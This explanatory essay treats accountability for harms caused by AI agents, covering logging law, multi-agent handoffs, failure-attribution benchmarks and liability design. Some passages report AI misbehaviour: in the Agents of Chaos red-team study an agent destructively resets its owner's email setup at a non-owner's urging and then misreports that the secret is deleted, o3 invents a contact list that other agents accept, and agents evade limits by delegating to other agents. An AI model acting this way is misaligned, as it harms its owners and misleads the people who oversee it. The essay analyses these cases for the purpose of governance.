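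In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Tesla's share was roughly $43 million of about $129 million in compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers fear future juries will blame them even when drivers act recklessly.

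Nobody can know how the jury would have divided the fault without the snapshot. Tesla argues that the dispute over the data did more harm than the data itself. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) says Bloom ruled its handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages, yet let the plaintiffs argue that the handling showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Her remark is only an opinion about the jurors' reasons, but it suggests losing track of evidence can cost a company far more than the judge's penalty.

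Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, several outside parties, including Florida's attorney general, filed briefs supporting Tesla. The appeal still appears to be pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla.

The plaintiffs got the snapshot because the car kept its own copy and the police had kept the car's computers. A company whose agent runs entirely in a vendor's cloud has no copy of its own unless it arranges to keep one. Tesla's explanation also shows that storing a record is not enough if staff can't find it. A deployer can test whether its staff can find records by picking an action the agent took six months ago and asking someone to produce everything the company holds about it.

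### What a missing record does in court

The injured person normally has to prove the case, so a missing record usually helps the defendant. American courts make a narrow exception for destroyed evidence. If a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party only if it intended to deprive the other side of them. Carelessness leads to milder remedies. The rule applies only to records that once existed, so it doesn't penalise a company for never having made them.

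Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the article lists the minimum contents, including when each use started and ended and who verified the results. It has no such list for other systems, so a vendor could reasonably ask whether it must log a blocked email or what an approver saw.

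Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's rules on human oversight, 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Six months would often be too short for a lawsuit. The plaintiffs in *Benavides*, for example, asked for the crash data four years after the crash.

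The revised Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

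If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This is much tougher than the American rule because it doesn't depend on intent. In Europe, a manufacturer that overlooked data on its own servers, as Tesla did, could face a presumption of defect for an honest mistake. The court must also presume a defect in two other situations:

- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
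- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also get a presumption by showing that a defect is likely or that it likely caused the harm. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

A vendor can't disclose a log it never made, so it may benefit from logging less. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by stating that the presumption for breaches of safety requirements covers products that lack legally required logging. But the AI Act's logging duties don't start until almost a year after the directive applies. Until then, a claimant will usually have to rely on another legal duty to log or on the provision about complexity.

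The directive would not help with most incidents that office agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A company that paid a fraudster can't use it. The insurer's customers can't use it either if their only complaint is that a garage saw their addresses, although they may have a claim under data protection law. The directive also mainly targets manufacturers, so it does little to divide blame between a deployer and its employees.

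### Who keeps the logs, and who appears in them

The AI Act requires each company to keep only the logs it controls. If the agent runs in the vendor's cloud, the deployer may control almost none of them, and even a local agent can leave evidence split between several companies. A deployer therefore needs a contract that entitles it to regular copies. A right to request copies after an incident is weaker, because by then the vendor may be in a dispute with the deployer.

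A vendor that expects lawsuits has reasons to log selectively. It could record every click by the user and approver but very little about its own changes to the model or the instructions. The log would look thorough but mostly contain evidence against the customer's staff. Before buying, a customer can ask for the complete log of a task that went wrong, including a blocked attempt, and check whether the vendor's changes appear in it.

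Good records can also protect the company that keeps them. Tesla's lawyer called the recovered snapshot "an amazingly helpful piece of information", though the jury still found against Tesla. A vendor may be able to rebut a presumption of defect by showing what its agent received and did, but without records it would need another way to do so.

More detailed logs also contain more personal information. If the insurer's log stores the leaked attachment, an intruder or a curious employee has one more place to find the details of 212 customers. EU data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but concede that they have not established which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit.

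One workable compromise is to keep the contents of emails for a short time under restricted access and a hash of each one for much longer. If the garage later produces its copy of the file, the insurer can hash it to confirm that it is what the agent sent. If no copy survives, nobody can recover the file's contents from the hash.

Logging is riskier for employees because it records their work all day. A record of how long an approver spent on each item, and how often she refused, can clear her of blame by showing that she had 300 items to get through. Her manager could also use it to rank approvers by speed, which would pressure her to stop reading the items. The company can forbid this, but the rule is hard to enforce unless the company also logs who opens the approval records and why.

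Records of changes to instructions, permissions and policies raise fewer of these problems. They involve fewer people, nearly all acting in an official role, and reveal little about anyone's working day. If the insurer had to cut its logging to protect privacy, it should keep these records, because without them the administrator who removed the rule on Monday would not appear in the investigation.

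## Recording handoffs between agents

In the insurer's leak, a claims handler asked for "the photos" and one agent carried out the whole request. Many companies divide such a job among several agents. For each handoff, investigators need another record to connect the leaked file to what the handler wanted.

### How a task travels

A coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, splits a goal into smaller tasks and gives them to specialised agents, which may call tools, outside services or further agents. Suppose the insurer's system makes five handoffs:

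1. The handler asks the coordinating agent to send the garage the photos from one claim.
2. The coordinating agent tells a document agent to prepare the file.
3. The document agent asks a search agent for the claim, but gives only its date.
4. The search agent finds all 213 claims from that date and passes them to another company's service, which combines them into one PDF.
5. The service passes the PDF to a mail agent, which emails it to the garage.

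The search agent did what the request told it to do. The mistake was in the third handoff, where the claim number got lost.

Other arrangements are harder to trace. In a pipeline, where each agent works on the previous one's output, Besanson notes that the agents in the middle may not see everything the user wanted. When agents work as equals, none is in charge of the whole task, so no agent is the obvious place to keep the full record.

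### Where the chain breaks

A log may not record which agent started a task. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that gives a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request, but not that the first agent started the task. At the insurer, a log like this would show the search agent reading 213 claims for no apparent reason, and investigators would start with the team that owns that agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes the same problem when one agent serves many people and the company doesn't log whose task it was doing.

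Agents can also hand over work without sending a message. Reid and colleagues recount an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans kept telling them it wasn't real. A log of messages alone would not show how the error spread, so the system also has to record which agent created each shared file and what the agent based it on.

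Another break occurs when the coordinating agent keeps only a summary of what the other agents did. Its log might read "document agent prepared the file, mail agent sent it", which is true but doesn't show where the other 212 claims came from. Besanson's rule is to keep each agent's full record and attach it under the handoff that started its work, so that the log forms a tree. With a flat list of events, a reader may be unable to tell which task an entry belongs to if two tasks run at once. A model can take in only so much text at a time, so developers have a good reason to give it a summary, but they can still store the full record.

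The chain can also break where the task leaves the company. The PDF service keeps its own log, and the insurer sees only what it sent and what came back. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared system for identifying agents, a shared log that shows any tampering, and a signature from each organisation on the part of the record that covers its own agents. A company that has signed its entries can't quietly change them later. The two logs also need something in common, such as a task number sent with the request, or nobody can match their entries.

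### How quickly the gaps add up

If the system records each handoff with 95% probability and failures are independent, the chance of having all five records is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 80% per handoff, it is about 33%. To have all five records 95% of the time, the insurer would need to record each handoff about 99% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent, and the result depends heavily on how they are related:

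| How failures are related | Whole chain survives at 95% per handoff | Whole chain survives at 80% per handoff |
|---|---|---|
| All five records fail together or not at all | 95% | 80% |
| Independent | 77% | 33% |
| Never more than one failure in a task | 75% | 0% |

When all the agents use one logging service, their records tend to fail together. Complete chains are then more common than when records fail independently, but an outage leaves the investigator with no records. If failures are independent and each handoff has a 95% chance of being recorded, nine in ten broken chains lack only one record, which an investigator may be able to infer from the others.

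The 0% in the table can easily happen in practice. If the insurer always records four of the five handoffs but never the one to the PDF service, it records 80% of its handoffs and never has a complete chain. A vendor that advertises the share of handoffs it records should also say how many chains are complete.

Gaps may also be more common in tasks that go wrong. Nian and colleagues note that records often miss or poorly represent errors, retries and handoffs. Suppose the insurer records 95% of handoffs on ordinary tasks but 80% once agents start retrying. For a task with five handoffs, its investigators will have a complete chain about 77% of the time if the task is ordinary, but about 33% of the time if agents are retrying.

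### What "the agent decided" leaves out

Besanson's framework, SARC, requires six facts about every action. For the search agent's database query, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Call chain | Handler, coordinating agent, document agent, search agent | Who asked, and through whom |
| Planner | Document agent | Which agent chose to search by date |
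| Executor | Search agent | Which agent ran the query |
| Tool | Customer database | Where the data came from |
| Authority | Read one claim | What the whole chain had permission to do |
| Rules checked | Valid login: passed | Nothing checked the number of claims |

Suppose the incident report reads only "the agent decided to send the file". A reader can't tell which of the four agents that means, whether the agent that ran the query also chose it, or what the handler had asked for. Besanson objects that such a summary hides whether somebody delegated the decision or the system made it alone. The sentence also doesn't mention a human, so readers may blame the only one they know of, who is probably the handler.

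The authority field does the most to protect the handler. Under Besanson's rule, an action may use only the permissions that everyone in the call chain has. The search agent can read every claim, but the handler may release only one, so a query made for her may return only that one. If the database checks only the search agent's login, it will return all 213 claims, and whoever designed that check bears much of the responsibility.

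Without such a rule, an agent can get around its limits by asking another agent for help. Reid and colleagues say language models are especially likely to comply because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. If the insurer bars its coordinating agent from emailing customer data in bulk but doesn't bar the mail agent, the coordinating agent can simply ask the mail agent to send the data. The person to question is then whoever connected the two agents without passing on the ban.

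Besanson tested SARC on simulated purchases, not on real incidents, so its value to investigators is still a matter of argument.

### Finding the faulty step in a transcript

Even if the log is complete, somebody has to find the step that caused the failure, and a transcript can run to hundreds of steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark to test whether software can do this. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with the agent at fault, the step where it went wrong and the reason.

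According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method at the time identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases but the responsible step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Finding the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Without access to a correct solution, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right agent in 52% of the logs from hand-built systems but the right step in 7% (*AgenTracer*, 2025).

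Methods have improved since then. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the transcript through a language model and uses the model's internal activity at each step rather than its written answer. A second, smaller network, trained on about 2,500 successful and failed runs, ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the cause of the failure. The table shows how often each method's first choice was the right step.

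| Test set | ReCast | Next best method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 33% | 24% | 6% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 36% | 31% | 13% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 27% | 26% | 6% |
| AFTraj-2K | 84% | 83% | 11% |
| Who&When Pro | 91% | 83% | 26% |

The high scores on the bottom two test sets are less impressive than they look, because Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other examples from the same collection and researchers deliberately inserted the errors in Who&When Pro. A company investigating its first serious incident has no such collection to train on, so it should expect results closer to the first four rows. The sample of hand-built systems is also small, at 58 transcripts.

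A method that is usually wrong about the exact step can still save an investigator time. On the Captain-Agent transcripts, the right step was among ReCast's top five choices 78% of the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, reports that access to the full record of a run significantly improved the results, and that rerunning the system improved them further. The benchmark covers only three multi-agent systems.

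These benchmarks define fault more narrowly than an employer or a court would. Jin and colleagues look for the earliest step at which a correction would have made the task succeed, and they consider only the agents' own actions. At the insurer, a perfect method would therefore identify the document agent's vague request but could not identify the administrator who removed the rule about attachments on Monday.

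The definition also assumes that each failure has one decisive step. When several errors combine and correcting any one of them would not have made the task succeed, *DCFA* (2026) picks the error whose correction would help most. That is sensible for debugging, but a manager who sees only the chosen error might discipline one team for a failure that three teams caused. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation", and recommends keeping a person responsible for any conclusion about cause that has serious consequences.

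### Recognising an agent by its wording

Sometimes only the text survives, because somebody has pasted an agent's answer into an email or a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose hiding a record of authorship in the wording. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. Their method gives each agent a secret key and uses it to shift those probabilities slightly, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding words. An auditor with all the keys can test each stretch of text against them. Where the best match changes, one agent's contribution probably ends and another's begins.

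In tests on undamaged text from groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. On Who&When transcripts with every agent's name removed, it identified the agent at fault in about 22% to 24% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for the alternatives. The second result is lower partly because finding the agent at fault is harder, since an auditor who knows who wrote every sentence may still not know which one caused the failure. The difference between the two results therefore does not measure the effect of removing the names.

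The method also works only if every agent uses it while writing and everyone trusts the auditor who keeps the keys. An outside company's agent that didn't use it would leave no signal. At the insurer, the method could show which agent wrote the message to the garage, but not which one chose the attachment or who had asked for it. It is a fallback for text that has lost its log, and it doesn't justify keeping a less detailed log.

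### The agent that wiped its own email

Responsibility can spread over several people even when only one agent is involved. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. One of them, Natalie, gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, Ash checked with her again, and she approved again.

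The agent then erased its local email setup and claimed that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Chris, who had not agreed to any of this, had to reinstall the email software.

The study leaves open whether the fault lies with the requester, the agent, the owner, the developers of the agent framework or the company that trained the model. The tests of control and knowledge narrow it down. Natalie, the requester, knew that the agent wasn't hers and twice confirmed a drastic step. In an ordinary office she would deserve most of the blame, but here the organisers had invited her to try to break the agents. Chris, the owner, had no part in the decision, though he could have limited what others could ask his agent to do.

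The designers also had some control. OpenClaw, the framework the agents ran on, gives an agent its owner's identity but no reliable way to verify who is giving an instruction. Requiring the owner's confirmation before a destructive command would probably have prevented the loss. The study also suggests blaming the framework's developers for the agent's unrestricted access to the computer's command line. But its description of the setup lists that access among the researchers' own choices, so responsibility for it seems to belong to the people who deployed the agent.

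Besanson's rule on authority would have stopped the reset. Natalie had no permission to reset Chris's email, so under the rule she and the agent had none when acting together, regardless of what the agent could do alone.

Later accounts of the incident show how a summary can mislead. Another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for deleting the password "without authorization", although the person who had supplied the password had asked for it to be deleted. The study's own discussion describes the agent deleting the owner's "entire mail server", while its detailed account describes the loss of a local setup.

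### Tracing the culprit or naming someone beforehand

A company can try to trace the decisive actor after an incident, or it can decide beforehand who will answer for each handoff.

Tracing is the fairer method when it works, because it is meant to find the people who had control and knowledge. At the insurer, it would lead from the document agent's request to whoever wrote that agent's instructions, and it would clear the handler. It can also identify someone nobody had thought to name beforehand. But it needs a complete chain, and the best automated methods still miss the exact step more than half the time on unfamiliar systems. Even better logs can't identify a culprit for some harms, which Reid and colleagues say have no decisive step because they emerge from many actions that were each reasonable.

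Naming someone beforehand avoids this difficulty. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person in charge of a particular safeguard, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor. The insurer could make the owner of the sending agent accountable for what a request contains, and the owner of the receiving agent accountable for ensuring that it rejects requests that are too vague. After the leak, two known people would have to explain the third handoff, even if nobody could yet say which was at fault. This applies Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands to each handoff. It also gives both owners a reason to keep good records, since either may need them as a defence.

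When a handoff is between companies, a contract can also assign responsibility. The insurer could accept responsibility for whatever it sends to the PDF service, and the service for anything it adds or sends to the wrong place. The contract can settle in advance what evidence counts and who resolves disputes. Without such terms, each company can blame the other for anything in the handoff that neither log recorded.

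Such assignments can be unfair too. A large vendor can write a contract that makes a small customer answer for nearly everything. An employee who can't inspect or stop a handoff is its owner in name only, like the junior employee listed for sixty agents. A contract doesn't bind outsiders, so the 212 customers can still complain to the insurer no matter what it has agreed with the PDF service. When an agent deals with strangers on the open internet, there may be no agreement at all. The insurer must then either refuse the handoff or accept that it alone may have to answer for the result.

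The two remedies work best for different purposes, which Baum and colleagues' distinction between answerability and blame helps explain. A named owner can owe the customers an explanation and a repair as soon as the leak is discovered, because that duty comes with the role. Discipline should wait until the record shows what she could have known and prevented. If the record is too incomplete to show that, the company can still require her to fix the handoff, but it has no good grounds for punishing her.

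## Checking a design before it goes live

After an incident, nobody can create a record that the system never made, or give an approver time she didn't have. A company can find many of these gaps before launch by imagining one specific failure and working out whom its design would expose. The check has three steps:

1. Decide who should answer for each kind of failure.
2. Check that each of these people will have control and knowledge, and that the company could later prove how much of each they had.
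3. Look for anyone else whom the records would make look guilty, and change the design so that they don't.

If somebody fails step 2, the company can supply what is missing or give the duty to a person who already has it.

Step 3 is hard to do on paper, because the designers already know how the system works. They can rehearse the failure instead. A tester sends a fraudulent email to a copy of the system that can't move real money, then gives the records to a colleague who wasn't involved and asks who caused the loss. If the colleague picks the wrong person, an investigator might do the same. The manager who designed the workflow shouldn't run this check alone, since the records may need to show that she caused the loss.

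### Who should answer for which failure

Only the user knows what she wanted, and she chose to give the task to an agent. That makes her the natural person to answer for a bad instruction, such as telling the agent to pay the wrong supplier. She is a poor choice to answer for most other failures, because she usually didn't choose the agent's tools or permissions.

A named owner gives everyone one person to contact, even before anyone knows what happened. The owner also stays while users come and go, so she can notice a recurring error that each user sees only once. If she has real authority over the agent, she should answer for leaving it running after repeated warnings.

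The deployer chose to use the agent, saves money by doing so, and controls staffing and permissions. It can usually pay, and an injured outsider can identify it without knowing how it works internally. These are very good reasons to make the deployer compensate outsiders. But a company can correct a fault only through particular employees, and naming the company doesn't establish which of them has to act.

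The best argument for holding the vendor responsible is that it built the product and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), adds that a vendor using AI in its own work chose to do so, selected the models and is best placed to test the output. If a vendor's AI coding tool puts a security hole in a customer's software, the customer will argue that the vendor is as responsible as it would be for a human programmer's mistake. Vendors reply that the customer's data and instructions shape the output, so a vendor that supplied a financial model may refuse to pay if the customer provided bad figures. Both arguments are sound, and they suggest that the vendor should be responsible for failures that a careful customer would also have had.

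A company can use all four by dividing the failures among them. For a payment agent, the user could be responsible for the task, the owner for stopping the agent after a warning, and the vendor for software that fails to apply its own settings. The approver would be responsible for the checks she has time to make, and the manager for the workflow and the quotas. The deployer would compensate outsiders in every case.

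### The person in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* similarly divides responsibility in advance. Someone sitting where she could take control of an authorised car while it drives itself is the "user-in-charge". She commits no offence through the way the car drives, but she can still be guilty over an unpaid toll, the place she leaves the car parked, or a journey in a car that was in an obviously dangerous state when she switched self-driving on.

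The Act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", generally responsible for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally. The government must set requirements meant to ensure that this company is reputable, financially sound and competent. A public register lists the company for each authorised vehicle or type of vehicle, so an outsider can look it up.

This immunity would be worth little if the car could hand back control a second before a crash. The car can issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take over by the end of a set period, and her immunity generally ends when the period does. The Act therefore directs the government to set requirements aimed at ensuring that:

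- anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- she has long enough to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car alerts her again when the period ends
- the car deals safely with the situation if she never responds

If the car fails to meet the last requirement and an offence results, she keeps her immunity. The British Act requires more than giving the human time, which was enough under the autopilot rules for Air France flight 447.

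An approval request is like a transition demand because both move responsibility to a human. Under the Act's standard, an approver would be responsible for a payment only if she received a request she could understand and had time to check it. If she didn't respond, the payment would stay on hold.

Under the Act, a user-in-charge who relies on the immunity in a criminal trial must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition period had ended. The best evidence will probably be the car's data, which she may not control, although the government can require the company to collect and share data.

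The Act also lets the government require the company to nominate a person responsible for the information the company gives the government. If that information is false in a way that matters for safety, the nominated person can commit the same offence as the company, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. She has a defence if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. She must also consent to being nominated, which is more protection than most listed owners of agents get, though an employee may find it hard to refuse her employer.

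Courts have had little chance to test this scheme. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that much of it still depended on further regulations. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

### Singapore's division by team

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a guide specifically for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

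IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests how to divide the work inside an organisation. Senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams define basic protections and test them with simulated attacks. Users attend training, follow the policies and report faults.

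This helps an investigator decide which team to question, but not which person. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, so a company could follow the advice by naming only a department, such as "Accounts". In a more specific example from the accounting firm PwC, an agent drafts internal reports, and a "use case owner" is accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring that humans oversee it properly. A technical team handles design and monitoring, and the people who use the drafts must check them first.

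Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, described to IMDA how it limits a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total payment. Special hardware blocks anything outside these limits and logs the attempt. The authorisation gives the director control beforehand and provides proof of what she approved. A maximum total wouldn't stop a payment to a fraudster's account, so a similar authorisation for supplier payments should also list the approved account numbers.

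IMDA also advises companies to check that human oversight keeps working, for instance by measuring how quickly approvers respond and how often they reject or change an action. Its suggestion to look for "outlier" humans is riskier, because if everyone else approves everything, the outlier is the one employee who reads the screen. A company should therefore use these figures to check its quotas and screens before it questions individuals.

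### What the terms of service already assign

When a company decides who should answer for an agent's actions, its suppliers' contracts may already make someone responsible. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users are responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". OpenAI's stated reason is that users decide what access, authority and instructions to give. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include changes to software and other systems.

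This is reasonable when a user gives an agent her credit card and sets no spending limit. It is much less reasonable when she sets a limit and the software exceeds it, but OpenAI's clause makes no exception for that case. Unlike the British Act, which sets conditions the car company must meet before its customer has to take over, these clauses impose no conditions on the vendor.

The services an agent visits can add their own terms. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes JPMorgan's terms of use, which hold users responsible for an agent even if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". A customer may therefore have accepted responsibility for the same payment in both the vendor's contract and the bank's terms.

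Other clauses limit how much a customer can recover. Every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of the output, excludes indirect losses and typically caps damages at the last 12 months' fees, according to the trade publication Reworked. Under such a cap, a company that pays €2,000 a month could recover at most €24,000. Contract data in Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* show that only 33% of AI vendors promise to cover certain claims against their customers (indemnification), and only 17% commit to full compliance with regulations.

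Many customers have probably never negotiated terms for agents. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many companies run agents under old contracts written for predictable software that a human controls. Before launch, a customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher liability cap when the agent breaks a limit the customer has set. It could also ask for evidence about the product, such as the "Auditability Card" that Nian and colleagues propose, a short standard form that reports how well a system supports an audit. They found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects, so a customer shouldn't assume that basic safeguards are in place.

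These contracts can't stop an unpaid supplier from claiming its money, and they don't settle whether an employer should discipline an approver. But an employee who uses a personal account for work may have accepted the vendor's terms herself, so employers have a good reason to provide company accounts.

### A payment of €240,000 under two designs

Suppose a company buys two agents from one vendor. The mail agent reads suppliers' emails and passes requests to the payment agent. One morning a clerk starts the daily payment run. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details, the mail agent passes them on, and the payment agent changes the supplier's account number. That afternoon an approver allows a €240,000 payment, and the money goes to the fraudster.

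The company could have set up the agents in two ways:

| Choice | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Clerks, approvers and agents share one login | People have their own logins, and each agent has its own identity and a token that names the clerk |
| Approval | One click on a screen with the supplier's name and the amount | A new account number waits until the approver has compared it with the old one and phoned the supplier on a number already on file |
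| Log | The time and type of each call | Also the values in each call, the approver's screen and every change of settings |
| Handoff | No record | A link from the change to the mail agent's request and the original email |

The product can run either way, but the vendor ships it with Design A as the default. The manager kept the default because it was faster, although the bank had warned her by phone about this kind of fraud. The agents' named owner works in IT and can't stop payments.

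In the tables below, "proof" means that the company could show how much control and knowledge a person had, whether that helps or harms them. Design A gives this result:

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Proof | Fair to blame? | Likely to get the blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Approver | Little | No | No | No | Yes |
| Owner | No | No | Partly | No | Possibly |
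| Manager | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deployer | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Bears the loss |
| Vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |

Blaming the manager would be fair, but nobody recorded the phone call or her decision to keep the default. The approver could have refused the payment but had no reason to, because the screen didn't show that the account number was new. She will probably still get the written warning, since the rota shows she was on approval duty that afternoon. The clerk may come under suspicion because he uses the same login, and the owner because her name is in the register.

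The vendor deserves part of the blame because it had built a safer screen and left it switched off, which anyone can confirm from the product and its manual. But the contract probably prevents the company from recovering much from the vendor, and the company will normally still owe the supplier the €240,000.

Design B would probably have stopped the fraud, because the supplier would have told the approver that its account hadn't changed. To compare the blame, suppose she had plenty of time to phone the supplier but didn't, and falsely recorded that she had phoned.

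| Party | Control | Knowledge | Proof | Fair to blame? | Likely to get the blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Approver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | No | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Manager | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Deployer | Yes | No | Yes | No | Bears the loss |
| Vendor | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The approver is now the right person to blame. She saw both account numbers, could have held the change, and knew she hadn't phoned. The company's phone records can show that she made no call. The handoff record clears the clerk by showing that the new number came from an email, not from his instructions. The manager, the company and the vendor knew that this kind of fraud exists, but they had provided a suitable check and had no sign that anyone was skipping it.

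Small changes in the facts would change these answers. If weekly figures showed approvers were confirming new accounts in 20 seconds, the manager had reason to know they weren't phoning. If the approver did phone, but criminals had taken over the supplier's line, it would be fair to blame nobody in the company.

The second table also shows that the owner still can't stop a payment under Design B. She fails step 2, so the company should give her that power or name someone in the treasury team instead.

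The company should fix the approval step before it introduces separate logins. If it adds the logins but keeps the one-click screen, it can prove who clicked, even though the approver still couldn't have known about the new account number.

The company can make all four changes because it governs both agents. If another firm ran the mail agent, the two firms would have to agree on what to record. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by whether one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share rules, or the agents meet on the open internet under no common authority. On the open internet, the company may be unable to get a record of the handoff and would then have to rely more on the phone call.

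### What Design B costs

In this example, the company makes 300 payments on each of 250 working days, ten suppliers a day change their bank details, and reviewers cost €48 an hour. That makes 2,500 changes of bank details a year, which is probably high for most firms.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning suppliers | 5 minutes per change | 208 |
| Phoning again | 5 more minutes for a quarter of the changes | 52 |
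| Comparing the numbers and noting the result | 1 minute per change | 42 |
| Checking a sample of approvals | 2 hours a month | 24 |
| Total | | 326 |

The reviewers' time adds up to about a sixth of one full-time job and costs roughly €15,700 a year. Design B covers that cost if it prevents one loss of €240,000 every 15 years. A firm with only two changes a week would need about 36 hours a year, mostly for the monthly checks. These figures leave out software, storage and connecting the systems, which could easily cost more than the reviewers in the first year.

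The phone call delays changes of bank details. If three-quarters of suppliers confirm within two working hours and the rest take a full working day longer, a change waits four working hours on average. A payment is late only if it falls due during that wait, so the company should phone when the request arrives rather than when the invoice is due. The other 290 or so payments a day don't wait for a call. Judging by Nian and colleagues' test, the extra logging should add only milliseconds to each step.

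The calls and notes take an approver about 73 minutes a day, so her manager has to reduce her other work by that much. If the manager keeps the old quota, the approver will have to skip some calls, and Design B's records will clearly show that she skipped them.

### Would strict liability make this unnecessary?

A critic could say that the law should make the organisation pay for any harm its agents cause, whether or not anyone was careless. A victim could then claim compensation without the logs or the name of the person who clicked. The organisation could insure itself, and it would have a financial reason to choose a safer design. These are serious advantages, and outsiders shouldn't have to wait for their money while the organisation works out which employee was at fault.

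In Britain, insurers meet other road users' civil claims over self-driving cars under a 2018 Act, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government can also order regulated companies that break the rules to provide redress, even for "annoyance". Parliament still had to decide separately whether the person in the driving seat commits an offence, because an insurer's payment can't settle whether she should go to prison.

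Strict liability would change very little in the case of the €240,000, since the company already bears the loss. It must still decide whether to discipline the approver. It may also want to recover money from the vendor or its own insurer, and each will ask whether the company followed the instructions and who approved the change. Even where strict liability applies, the party that pays often has a claim against somebody else. The 2018 Act, for example, lets an insurer that has paid a victim recover the money from others liable for the accident.

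If the police suspect that an employee helped the fraudster, Design A also leaves everyone who used the shared login under criminal suspicion. The Post Office's sub-postmasters had a similar problem because they couldn't show that someone else might have altered their accounts.

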